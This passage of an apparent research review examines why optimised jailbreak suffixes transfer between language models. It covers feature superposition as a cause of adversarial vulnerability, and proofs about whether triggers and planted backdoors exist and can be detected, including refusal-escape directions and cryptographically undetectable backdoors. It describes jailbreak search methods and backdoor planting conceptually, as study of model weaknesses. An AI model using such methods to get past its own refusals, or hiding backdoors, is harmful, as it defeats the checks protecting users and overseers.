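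Meade and colleagues, however, found that suffixes didn't transfer reliably in either direction between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which come from the same developer, had much the same training, and are presumably very similar inside. Part of the reason is that many of those suffixes barely worked even on the model they were optimised on. Another possible reason is overfitting. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) attributes the poor transfer of optimised strings to it. A search that keeps any token swap that helps on one model will collect many small effects that exist only in that model, which would fit the fragility of optimised strings.

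So an unreadable suffix probably transfers only in part. Its push against refusal could carry over, because many models have a refusal direction and similar models may respond to some of the same tokens. (The theory that models store overlapping features also predicts transfer between similar models.) The small effects fitted to one set of weights would be lost. Researchers could test this with existing methods by making ordinary GCG suffixes on all 20 of the models, keeping those that clearly work on the model they were made on, and checking whether the push on a second model rises with its similarity to the first.

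### Transfer to leading systems

Reports from 2026 about the most capable commercial models are thin and don't quite agree. In CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (24 September 2026), Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI discussed jailbreaks found on small open models that transferred directly to frontier systems. The published summary doesn't include system names, dates or success rates. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 GCG paper, so he may have been talking about that work.

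Adam Gleave, of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, gave a less dramatic account in another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. According to its summary, gibberish attacks still work, but strings found on open models now transfer less well as companies' training methods have grown apart. Attackers now tend to search for strings on the target model itself, using only its replies. Angell said in February that suffixes of this kind no longer work well on most models.

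If shared representations cause transfer, growing differences in training would reduce it, so Gleave's account fits the theory. But Angell and colleagues also draw on the idea that models converge on the same representations as they improve, which should make transfer easier over time. Both could be true if models have become more alike in how they represent ordinary text but less alike in how they learn to refuse, a difference raised in the seminar objection. Better safety training could also explain the decline in transfer without any change in similarity. There are no published transfer rates for the newest systems to help decide between these explanations.

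## Interference between features as a general cause

Similar representations may explain why two models fail on the same string, but not why either model fails at all. One proposed cause, which would apply to almost any neural network, is that a network has to represent far more properties of its input than it has numbers to represent them with, so their representations overlap. An attacker may then be able to change how the network represents one property by changing unrelated ones.

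### More features than dimensions

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked this idea out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They gave each feature its own direction, so that a network's internal state is the sum of the directions of its active features:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ is how strongly the input activates it. Later parts of the network read feature $j$ by measuring how far the state extends along $v_j$. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write that reading as

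$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from other active features. Interference vanishes if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ such directions. Storing more than $n$ features is called superposition. Some superposition is unavoidable. Llama 3 8B, for example, picks its next token by comparing a state of 4,096 numbers with more than 128,000 token directions.

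The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so each fully active feature lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5.

| Fully active features | Reading of first | Reading of second | Reading of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
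| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network can read all three correctly by treating negative readings as zero. When two are active, the readings are too low but still in the right order. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the state is the same as if none were active.

This interference seldom increases the training loss much, because the features are rarely active together. If each of three features is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is active in about 2.9% of inputs, exactly two in about 0.03%, and all three in one in a million. The network can therefore represent the third feature with little added loss.

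Suppose the first feature marked a harmful request, and the other two marked cooking and old legal documents. Adding recipe terms and legal phrases to a harmful request would then cancel the first feature. The angles between the features would fully explain this, although the meanings of the words would give no reason to expect it.

In a real model the overlaps are mostly much smaller, and the network can learn to ignore weak readings, so an attacker has to combine many features. Suppose 100 active features each have an overlap of 0.01 or −0.01 with the target. If the signs are random, the overlaps largely cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 in either direction. If an attacker selects 100 features with negative overlaps, the total is −1, which is enough to cancel a fully active target. This could be why a random suffix left the refusal direction strong in Arditi and colleagues' test,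 while an optimised suffix of the same length did not.

### Changing superposition on purpose

Elhage and colleagues had linked superposition to adversarial attacks in their toy networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* with one theoretical argument and three sets of experiments.

The theoretical argument is that superposition would account for six known facts about attacks on image classifiers. On this account, for example, the changes to an image look like noise because they activate many features that share only their overlap with the target. A new classifier learned something real from the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues because those images contained odd combinations of useful features. The list is good, but most of these facts were known before anyone proposed the explanation, so the experiments matter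 more.

The first experiment used small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying sparsity, which is how often each feature is zero. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, so a network trained on them stores more of them. They trained 30 networks at different sparsity levels, then changed each input by up to 10% of the average input's length in the direction that did the most damage.

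Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped once, where features pair up in opposite directions, perhaps because each feature then has only one other that can interfere with it. Sparsity also changes the test data, so varying it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should, if anything, have made the sparse networks look less vulnerable.

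The second experiment tested the reverse direction by training new networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. These networks became more robust and also stored fewer features at the same sparsity. Among the networks compared in detail, those trained this way had about half the average overlap between features. They were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of features must matter as well.

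The last experiment used ResNet18, a real image classifier. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had hardened to different degrees, and used the reconstruction error as a stand-in. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust versions better, as the theory predicts. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but a hardened classifier may represent less detail about each image, which would make its states easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap less.

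In the last stage of the ordinary network, a strong attack that changes the image in several steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. A weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. So strong attacks typically activate extra features, but an attack may be able to succeed without them.

If superposition is the main cause, developers who wanted to remove the weakness would have to accept a less capable model or pay for a larger one. A network with 20 dimensions could store only 20 of the 100 features without overlap.

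### Attacks worked out from the weights

Gorton and Lewis showed that superposition and vulnerability rise and fall together. Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the arrangement of features determines which attack works. In their toy task, each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the network has to compress the list before it answers. The right answer is the class with the most evidence. The task has a big advantage over images because the researchers can recalculate the right answer after any attack.

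Suppose a network represents four classes in two dimensions, with directions pointing right, up, left and down. An input with evidence of 1 for the first class and 0.7 for the second gives the state (1, 0.7), and the network correctly picks the first. Adding evidence of 0.4 for the third class, which points left, changes the state to (0.6, 0.7). The network then picks the second class, although the first still has the most evidence and the added evidence was for the third.

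For a linear network like this, the most efficient change $\delta$ for turning class $s$ into class $t$ has a simple formula:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

The matrix $W_e$ compresses the input, and the network reads the two classes along the directions $w_s$ and $w_t$. In the four-class example, the formula gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), so the attacker should change the evidence for the two irrelevant classes as much as for the two relevant ones. Anyone with the weights can calculate this before trying an attack.

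Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with attacks found by an automated search. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The match would be close with or without superposition, because the search follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the difference between the two classes is exactly this formula.

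A team on a summer research fellowship independently repeated the toy experiments and found that when every class had its own dimension, the attacks still pointed in the predicted direction but rarely succeeded. The change in the attacks' success rate is therefore stronger evidence for superposition than their direction. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

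| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The replication shows the same trend as the original paper, though individual figures differ by up to 19 points. Some of the gap arises because the replication trained its networks four times as long. It also started its attacks from random points, a step that the original paper describes but the released code leaves out.

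In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others. This removed the overlap for a single feature and left the rest of the network in superposition. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for the separated class.

### Why the same attack works on two networks

The formula depends only on the angles between directions. If one network's arrangement of directions is a rotated copy of another's, the angles are the same, so the best attack is the same too. Stevinson and colleagues predicted that attacks would transfer better between networks the more consistently training produces the same arrangement.

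One experiment used seven classes in two dimensions and changed only which classes tended to be active together. When the classes were independent, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the classes came in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours were often active together, this also fixed their order in the networks, and 98% of attacks transferred.

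The replication found the same trend but different rates. The arrangement also depended on how much room the network had. Stevinson and colleagues reported that paired classes end up at right angles, but in the replication, the two members of a pair merged into almost the same direction when the network had little room.

Language models from different developers train on largely similar text, so the same properties of text tend to occur together in their training data. By this account, their features should be arranged in partly similar ways, which would help explain the link Angell and colleagues found between similar representations and transfer. However, the 98% comes from an extremely orderly data set, and natural text presumably constrains the arrangement much less.

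### The test on image models

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, image classifiers built much like language models, with a narrow layer just before the final choice of class. One attack made a classifier label a truck as a car. It also made "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely, as expected from the angles between the class directions.

They measured how well the angles predicted such side effects, leaving out the original class and the target. For ten classes, the correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. For 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Strong weight decay produced the same pattern without a narrow layer, because the networks then used only a few of their dimensions.

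The high correlations partly follow from the geometry. In two dimensions, any change that makes the model classify a truck as a car has to move the state roughly from one class direction towards the other, and the angles between class directions determine the effects on the remaining classes. The low correlation is more informative because the researchers calculated it from successful attacks too, so attacks still worked when the final layer had enough room for every class. Interference between the classes in that layer can't have been the only weakness, although features in earlier layers may still have overlapped.

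Stevinson and colleagues are careful about this. They claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that vulnerability requires it.

### The step to language models

Neither of these studies attacked a language model. The closest attempt is *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, by Wilkinson and Anley of the security company NCC Group. They started with a classifier of handwritten digits and forced its features through a layer with only two dimensions, which lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 94.3%. In that layer, the features for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. Using these positions instead of a search, they drew a figure by hand that combined a 3 and a 0, and the classifier labeled it a 5.

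Wilkinson and Anley then measured overlaps in Gemma 2, using features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer. For an average feature, the most strongly overlapping other feature had a similarity of 0.49, and the 27th had 0.25. Any four of those 27, fully active together, would therefore imitate the target feature. Interference thus looks surprisingly practical in a real language model, although they acknowledge that features with related meanings probably account for some of the overlap. These overlaps are also positive, so they would switch a feature on, whereas cancelling a refusal would take negative overlaps.

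Wilkinson and Anley didn't attack Gemma, and they point out an obstacle to doing so. All the features in their digit classifier meet in one layer, but in a language model the features of different tokens sit at different positions, and attention has to bring them together before they can interfere. Wilkinson and Anley couldn't see how an attacker would get attention to gather an unnatural combination of features. The work on suffixes suggests that a search can do this, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful suffixes dominate what attention delivers to the end of the prompt. But they didn't check whether these contributions cancel refusal through overlaps between unrelated features.

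Text attacks can also make larger changes than image attacks. The changes to an image have to be tiny, so the theory has to explain how a lot of small effects add up. A 20-token suffix is a large change, and a few of its tokens could have strong effects for ordinary reasons, for example by making the request look like a programming task. A shift in several features during a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence for interference. The newsletter feature in Kumar and Ahuja's study is a more promising case, if they interpreted it correctly.

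Adding up overlaps may also be too simple for language models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steers a language model to four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it. Two other vectors each steered the model well to their own task, but their sum steered it to a third, unrelated task. The second result looks a lot like interference, but the first doesn't fit the simple formula, in which interference grows in proportion to activation. An attack predicted from angles alone could therefore fail in a real model or have a different effect.

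### Clean neurons and crowded directions

In October 2026, Cammarata's widely discussed essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questioned whether superposition is as common as researchers had assumed. The classic evidence for superposition was that many neurons, the individual units of a network, seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both contain, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). *Media Monitor* also quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who objects that the essay is little more than a hunch.

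Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and the whole argument a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in an Anthropic fellowship programme, supports the hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seems to mix unrelated concepts because it activates for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the same word, "John".

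*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reports that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have one role that clearly matters most, although some do have several. Owen Lewis is an author of both this paper and the one that attributes attacks to superposition.

The two positions are compatible, because neurons that each respond to a single feature can still write overlapping vectors. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains, a neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 such neurons, but the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors can't all be at right angles. In the three-feature example, each feature could have a neuron that responds to nothing else, but the three neurons' vectors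 would still be at 120 degrees to one another and would still cancel when added together.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that features have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, which can create connections between them that serve no purpose. This would be true even with a perfect list of features. The same research group had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they linked were never active together. Training would do little to correct such connections, and an unusual string might activate them.

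Small effects could also add up because many neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, this number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons fell, but the interference formula sums contributions from all active neurons.

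Strong activations could also matter. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write text for particular neurons, using descriptions of what each neuron does. Some of this text activated its target neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the three-feature example, a single unrelated feature at twice its normal strength would cancel the first feature.

Cammarata's argument weakens one part of the superposition account. If networks mostly group related things together, fewer of the important overlaps may be between unrelated features, and more triggers should have an understandable connection to their effect. Cammarata's retrained image networks offer a way to test this. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. If these networks are as easy to fool as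 the original, hard-to-interpret neurons weren't the main weakness, and the cause would have to be overlap between directions or something else.

Clean neurons would also make a direct test on jailbreak strings much easier. For a working suffix, researchers could multiply each neuron's activation by the overlap between its output vector and the refusal direction, then rank the neurons by how much they lower refusal. If the top neurons were a few for things like computer code or numbered lists, the suffix would be working mainly through its content. If the drop in refusal came from thousands of neurons with no connection to refusal, that would point to interference. Researchers could then edit the output vectors of those unrelated neurons to be at right angles to the refusal direction, much as Stevinson and colleagues did with one class. If interference is the cause, the suffix should stop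 working while the model still answers harmless questions as before.

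## What has been proved about the existence and detection of triggers

Interference is one possible mechanism, and experiments can test it. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that triggers must exist whatever the mechanism, or that nobody can reliably detect them. How much such a proof explains depends on its assumptions, and some jailbreak results assume much of what needs explaining.

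### A model as a mixture of two authors

Training text comes from many sources, some polite and some vile. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the bad part before there is any prompt. The mixture applies to whole texts, as if a coin toss at the start picked one of two authors, who then had to write everything. A prompt is evidence about which author is at work, and Bayes' rule gives the weight of the bad part after a prompt $s$:

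$$w(s) = \frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)}$$

Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of $\alpha = 0.0001$, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad part as under the good one. The weight of the bad part is then 9% after 10 sentences, 62% after 14 and 99% after 20.

The theorem has two further conditions. First, the two parts must be distinguishable through prompts. For each new sentence in text generated by the bad part, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that part to its probability under the other must exceed some positive number $\beta$ on average, however long the text already is. In the example, $\beta$ is about $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Second, the bad part must behave badly after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues score sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad part's average score must never exceed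 some negative number $\gamma$.

Under these conditions, there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the example needs 19 sentences.

Because $\alpha$ enters only through its logarithm, making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds just ten sentences. Sampling 100 replies and having the developer show the user only the best-behaved one adds about seven sentences.

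Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so as a stand-in Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable. They then prompted the original with the copy's sentences. From their measurements they estimated that about three sentences would change the original's behaviour, and the actual number was similar. The model's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

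They also estimated that $\beta$ was five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before chat training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. In the example, making the bad part 100 million times rarer would raise the number of sentences it needs to reach half the weight from 14 to 40. If $\beta$ also rose fivefold, the number would fall to 8. However, they had trained the stand-in to differ from the chat model, which may account for some of the large $\beta$.

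### What the mixture assumption leaves out

The condition that the bad part stays bad is easy to miss. One critic offered a counterexample, a model that can write only three sentences, A, B and C, of which only C is bad. With or without a prompt, it writes A 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it writes C if there is no prompt and B if there is one. The model splits into two parts that never write the same sentence, but no prompt makes C likely.

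The critic withdrew the example after another reader pointed out that its bad part stops being bad once there is a prompt, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The critic still thought there was very little to learn from the theorem, because if one part of the model is bad after every prompt, and a prompt can always add evidence for that part, then enough evidence will unsurprisingly make bad behaviour likely.

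The other reader argued that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption. No prompt can worsen a model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence with probability $\alpha$ every time. Such a model isn't a mixture of the required kind, because its chance of writing ten bad sentences in a row is $\alpha^{10}$, whereas a model that picked a bad author at the start with probability $\alpha$ would do so with a probability of about $\alpha$. The assumption also fails if a model can disregard part of a prompt or change character partway through a text. Chat models can presumably do both to some extent, since developers train them to answer rude users politely.

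The theorem doesn't cover short meaningless strings, which is its biggest gap in explaining odd strings. Wolf and colleagues construct their prompts by sampling text from the bad part, so the prompts are several sentences of bad behaviour, similar to jailbreaks that use a persona or a long series of example conversations. For a 20-token suffix to raise the bad part's weight from 0.0001 to half, each token would have to be about 1.6 times as likely under the bad part as under the good one, on average. That could happen by accident, since neither part has learned much about gibberish, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

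### Harmful answers that remain possible

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) uses a framework that does allow for gibberish. It splits a prompt into a concept, such as how to bake a cake, and a query, which is all the wording around the concept. The attacker may change only the query. One example of a valid prompt is a question about James Bond followed by random symbols. People can still understand this prompt, although it appears in no training text.

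They make two main assumptions about the model and the attacker. The first is that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but doesn't remove them from the set of answers the model could give. The second is that the attacker can find queries that move the model's answer probabilities up to a distance $\varepsilon$ towards harmful answers. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least

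$$1 - \gamma_s\Big(1 - \Phi\big(a + \sqrt{n-1}\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers, $a$ grows with the share of them that are harmful, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which approaches 1 as its argument grows. With a million possible answers, an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.005 adds 5 to the argument, and $\Phi(5)$ is above 0.999999.

The factor $\gamma_s$ can undo this result. It measures how densely training concentrates models in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with models spread evenly over all possible behaviour. Very good safety training would make $\gamma_s$ so large that the guaranteed probability would drop below zero, and the result would then guarantee nothing. The second assumption is an even bigger problem for explaining the failures, because Su and colleagues assume that a few odd tokens can move the answer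 probabilities, and an explanation would have to show why they can.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, need no such assumption about the attacker. They proved that for almost any setting of the weights, a GPT-style network can produce any final internal state from some input. The argument uses the rescaling that most modern models apply before each layer. Because of it, the layer's own contribution can't exceed a fixed size, and the network adds that contribution to the layer's input $x$:

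$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Here LN is the rescaling and $f$ is the layer. In one dimension, if $f$ stays between −3 and 3 and has no jumps, $g$ runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as $x$ does, so it takes every value in between. A theorem by Brouwer extends this to any number of dimensions.

To demonstrate their result, Jiang and Haghtalab found an input that made GPT-2, a 2019 model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 New York Times article. But the input consisted of freely chosen numbers, not text. A user can supply only the embeddings in the vocabulary, which are isolated points in the space of possible inputs, and Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks with ordinary prompts. They also point out that the existence of an input doesn't mean anyone can find it efficiently.

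### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look at small changes to a harmful request. Ideally, a model's decision to refuse would depend only on how harmful it takes the request to be. A refusal-escape direction is a change to the input that pushes the model from refusing towards answering but leaves its reading of the harm intact:

$$R_Y(X) = P_{U(X)^{\perp}}\big(J(X)^{*}\,Y\big)$$

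$X$ is the list of input embeddings, and $Y$ is the direction in the model's final internal state that separates answering from refusing (a relative of the refusal direction). The matrix $J(X)$ contains the rates at which the final state changes with the input, so $J(X)^*Y$ is the small change to the input that most efficiently moves the model toward answering. $U(X)$ contains the changes that would alter the model's representation of the harm, and the projection $P$ removes these changes.

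Suppose the input had only three numbers, the most efficient change was (2, 1, 2), and only the first number affected the reading of harm. The refusal-escape direction would be (0, 1, 2), so an attacker could leave the first number alone and change the other two.

Chen and colleagues prove that every such direction is an exact sum of contributions from attention, the MLP layers, the rescaling steps, the residual connections, and a "terminal source", which is the part of $Y$ that doesn't align with the model's representation of harm by the end of the network. If a model's tendency to answer depended partly on formatting, for instance, an attacker could change the formatting without making the request any less harmful.

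The contributions from rescaling, the residual connections and the terminal source vanish only under exact mathematical conditions. Otherwise they are present almost everywhere. Removing the escape directions would require attention and the MLP layers to cancel them while still producing good answers to harmless requests. All the functions involved are analytic, so their values in one small region determine their values throughout the connected region around it. If cancelling the escape directions requires a different function from answering harmless requests, no setting of the weights can provide both, and there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

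Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the two functions differ in any particular model. Even if they do, the theorem rules out only exact cancellation. The function $1/(1+e^{-50x})$ is analytic and never reaches zero, but it is below $10^{-21}$ when $x$ is −1 and practically 1 when $x$ is 1. A network could similarly make the escape directions too weak to matter near harmful requests and still behave normally elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say that partial suppression may be enough, and the theorem doesn't show that it would impair the model's behavior elsewhere.

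Their experiments used five open models and five kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, with 100 successful cases for each combination. They gradually changed the embeddings of the harmful request into those of the jailbreak and found that nearly all of the shift towards answering came from refusal-escape directions. However, they had represented the model's reading of harm by a single direction. A 50-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B has about 200,000 input numbers, so removing one direction leaves nearly all of the input space, and almost any successful change would count as an escape. They also took that direction from the original request, where by construction it matched the model's whole tendency to refuse. When they added blank positions to the request, any influence from those positions also counted as an escape.

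Many intermediate inputs already worked as jailbreaks within the first 5% of the way. These inputs are mixtures of embeddings that correspond to no text, but they suggest that the boundary between refusing and answering can be very close to a refused request.

Unlike the mixture theorem, the definition covers gibberish as easily as readable text. It doesn't cover every jailbreak, because it requires the harmfulness signal to stay high, and of the three types that Chua and colleagues measured, only persona attacks left it high. Chen and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether escape directions cause jailbreaks. Testing this would require suppressing the directions and seeing whether attacks fail.

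### The Gödel-style proof

In June 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. NIST's announcement compares the result to Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks some set of prompts and a checker that can verify proofs about those prompts. The set is infinite if prompts can be any length, because adding a harmless sentence before a blocked prompt gives another prompt that should be blocked. He then considers the statement that every program that outputs a blocked prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits.

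For any $n$, the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many short programs. A program could search through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some blocked prompt, and then output that prompt. Apart from the number $n$, the program has a fixed length, say 5,000 bits. If $n$ is a million, writing it down takes another 20 bits. A 5,020-bit program would then output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any blocked prompt.

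This part is a version of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. But the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and it concerns prompts that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which doesn't follow. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because no prompt evades it even though the checker still can't verify the statement about program lengths.

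Vassilev's version for limited prompt lengths also has a problem in one of its two cases, where the statement is false and the checker is therefore right not to verify it.

The proof doesn't require the system to answer any particular prompts, so it doesn't show that every useful guardrail fails. A proof of that would have to specify which prompts the system must answer and show that no rule can separate them from the harmful ones. NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover from failures is sensible, but the experience of the past few years supports it much better than the theorem does.

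### Planted triggers that no efficient test can find

The strongest result on detection concerns triggers that someone has planted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

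Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ one with such a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $D$,

$$\big|\Pr[D(h)=1] - \Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In other words, the test gives practically the same results whether or not there is a backdoor.

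The theorem has two versions, and both depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. If the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The tester can't efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. For a tester who can also read all the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for two simple kinds of network that rely on randomly chosen features, neither of which is a language model.

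The result also affects the search for accidental triggers. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in those classifiers, the backdoored version passes the same efficient tests but can be fooled on every input. No efficient inspection of the finished classifier could then certify that it has no triggers.

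This is a worst case, in which a skilled adversary designs the backdoor to be hidden. It doesn't follow that typical planted triggers are this hard to find, and there is even less reason to think so of triggers nobody planted. GCG, for example, regularly finds jailbreak suffixes in open models.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can hide by adding examples to the training data. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with $m$ similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule with an error rate no higher than the attacker's. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

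Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. The first of two secret rules checked whether the number in one position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied this rule to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The second rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. Both sides' models were only about 50% accurate on it, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

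The defender in this theorem already has examples of the trigger, which is a large advantage. For a single fixed phrase, like those that Souly and colleagues planted, one recorded use might be enough to reveal the phrase. Kaneko's result doesn't help find the first example or detect that there is a backdoor. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers who can edit the weights directly. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 to build cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind language models.

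### Why existence does not identify a string

Existence proofs can explain why blocking trigger strings one after another never eliminates them all, because another always exists if the proofs' assumptions hold. They can also explain why models from different developers all have triggers, because most of the assumptions concern features that these models share.

For the same reason, they can't identify which strings are triggers. The weight of the bad part, the number of possible answers and the rescaling before each layer are properties of a whole model, so they don't distinguish one string from another. The small models that Chang and colleagues pretrained separately on the same text presumably had very similar values for all three, yet many prompts that reliably got past one model did not reliably get past another.

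That a working string exists is also a very weak claim when there are $10^{94}$ possible strings. If one in $10^{50}$ worked, there would be $10^{44}$ working strings, but a billion random tries every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have found none of them. GCG can succeed in a single run because it uses the gradient for one model and request.

Refusal-escape directions come closest to identifying a trigger string, because they also depend on the particular weights and request. Ranking every token by how far it would move the input along such a direction would be almost the same calculation that GCG uses to shortlist its swaps. It would be just as crude, so the only way to know whether a candidate works is still to run the model on it.

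## How far failures can be forecast

If one attempt in 10,000 gets past a model's refusals, then 10,000 independent attempts will include at least one success with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

So the chance of a failure may be predictable even when the string that causes it is not.

The calculation goes wrong when some requests get through far more often than others and someone uses the average rate. Suppose half of the requests in a test get through once in 100 attempts and the other half once in 100,000. The average rate is about one in 200, so the formula predicts that 99% of requests will have got through after 1,000 attempts. The real figure is about 50%, because nearly all of the easier half get through but only 1% of the harder half do.

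### The power law of repeated attempts

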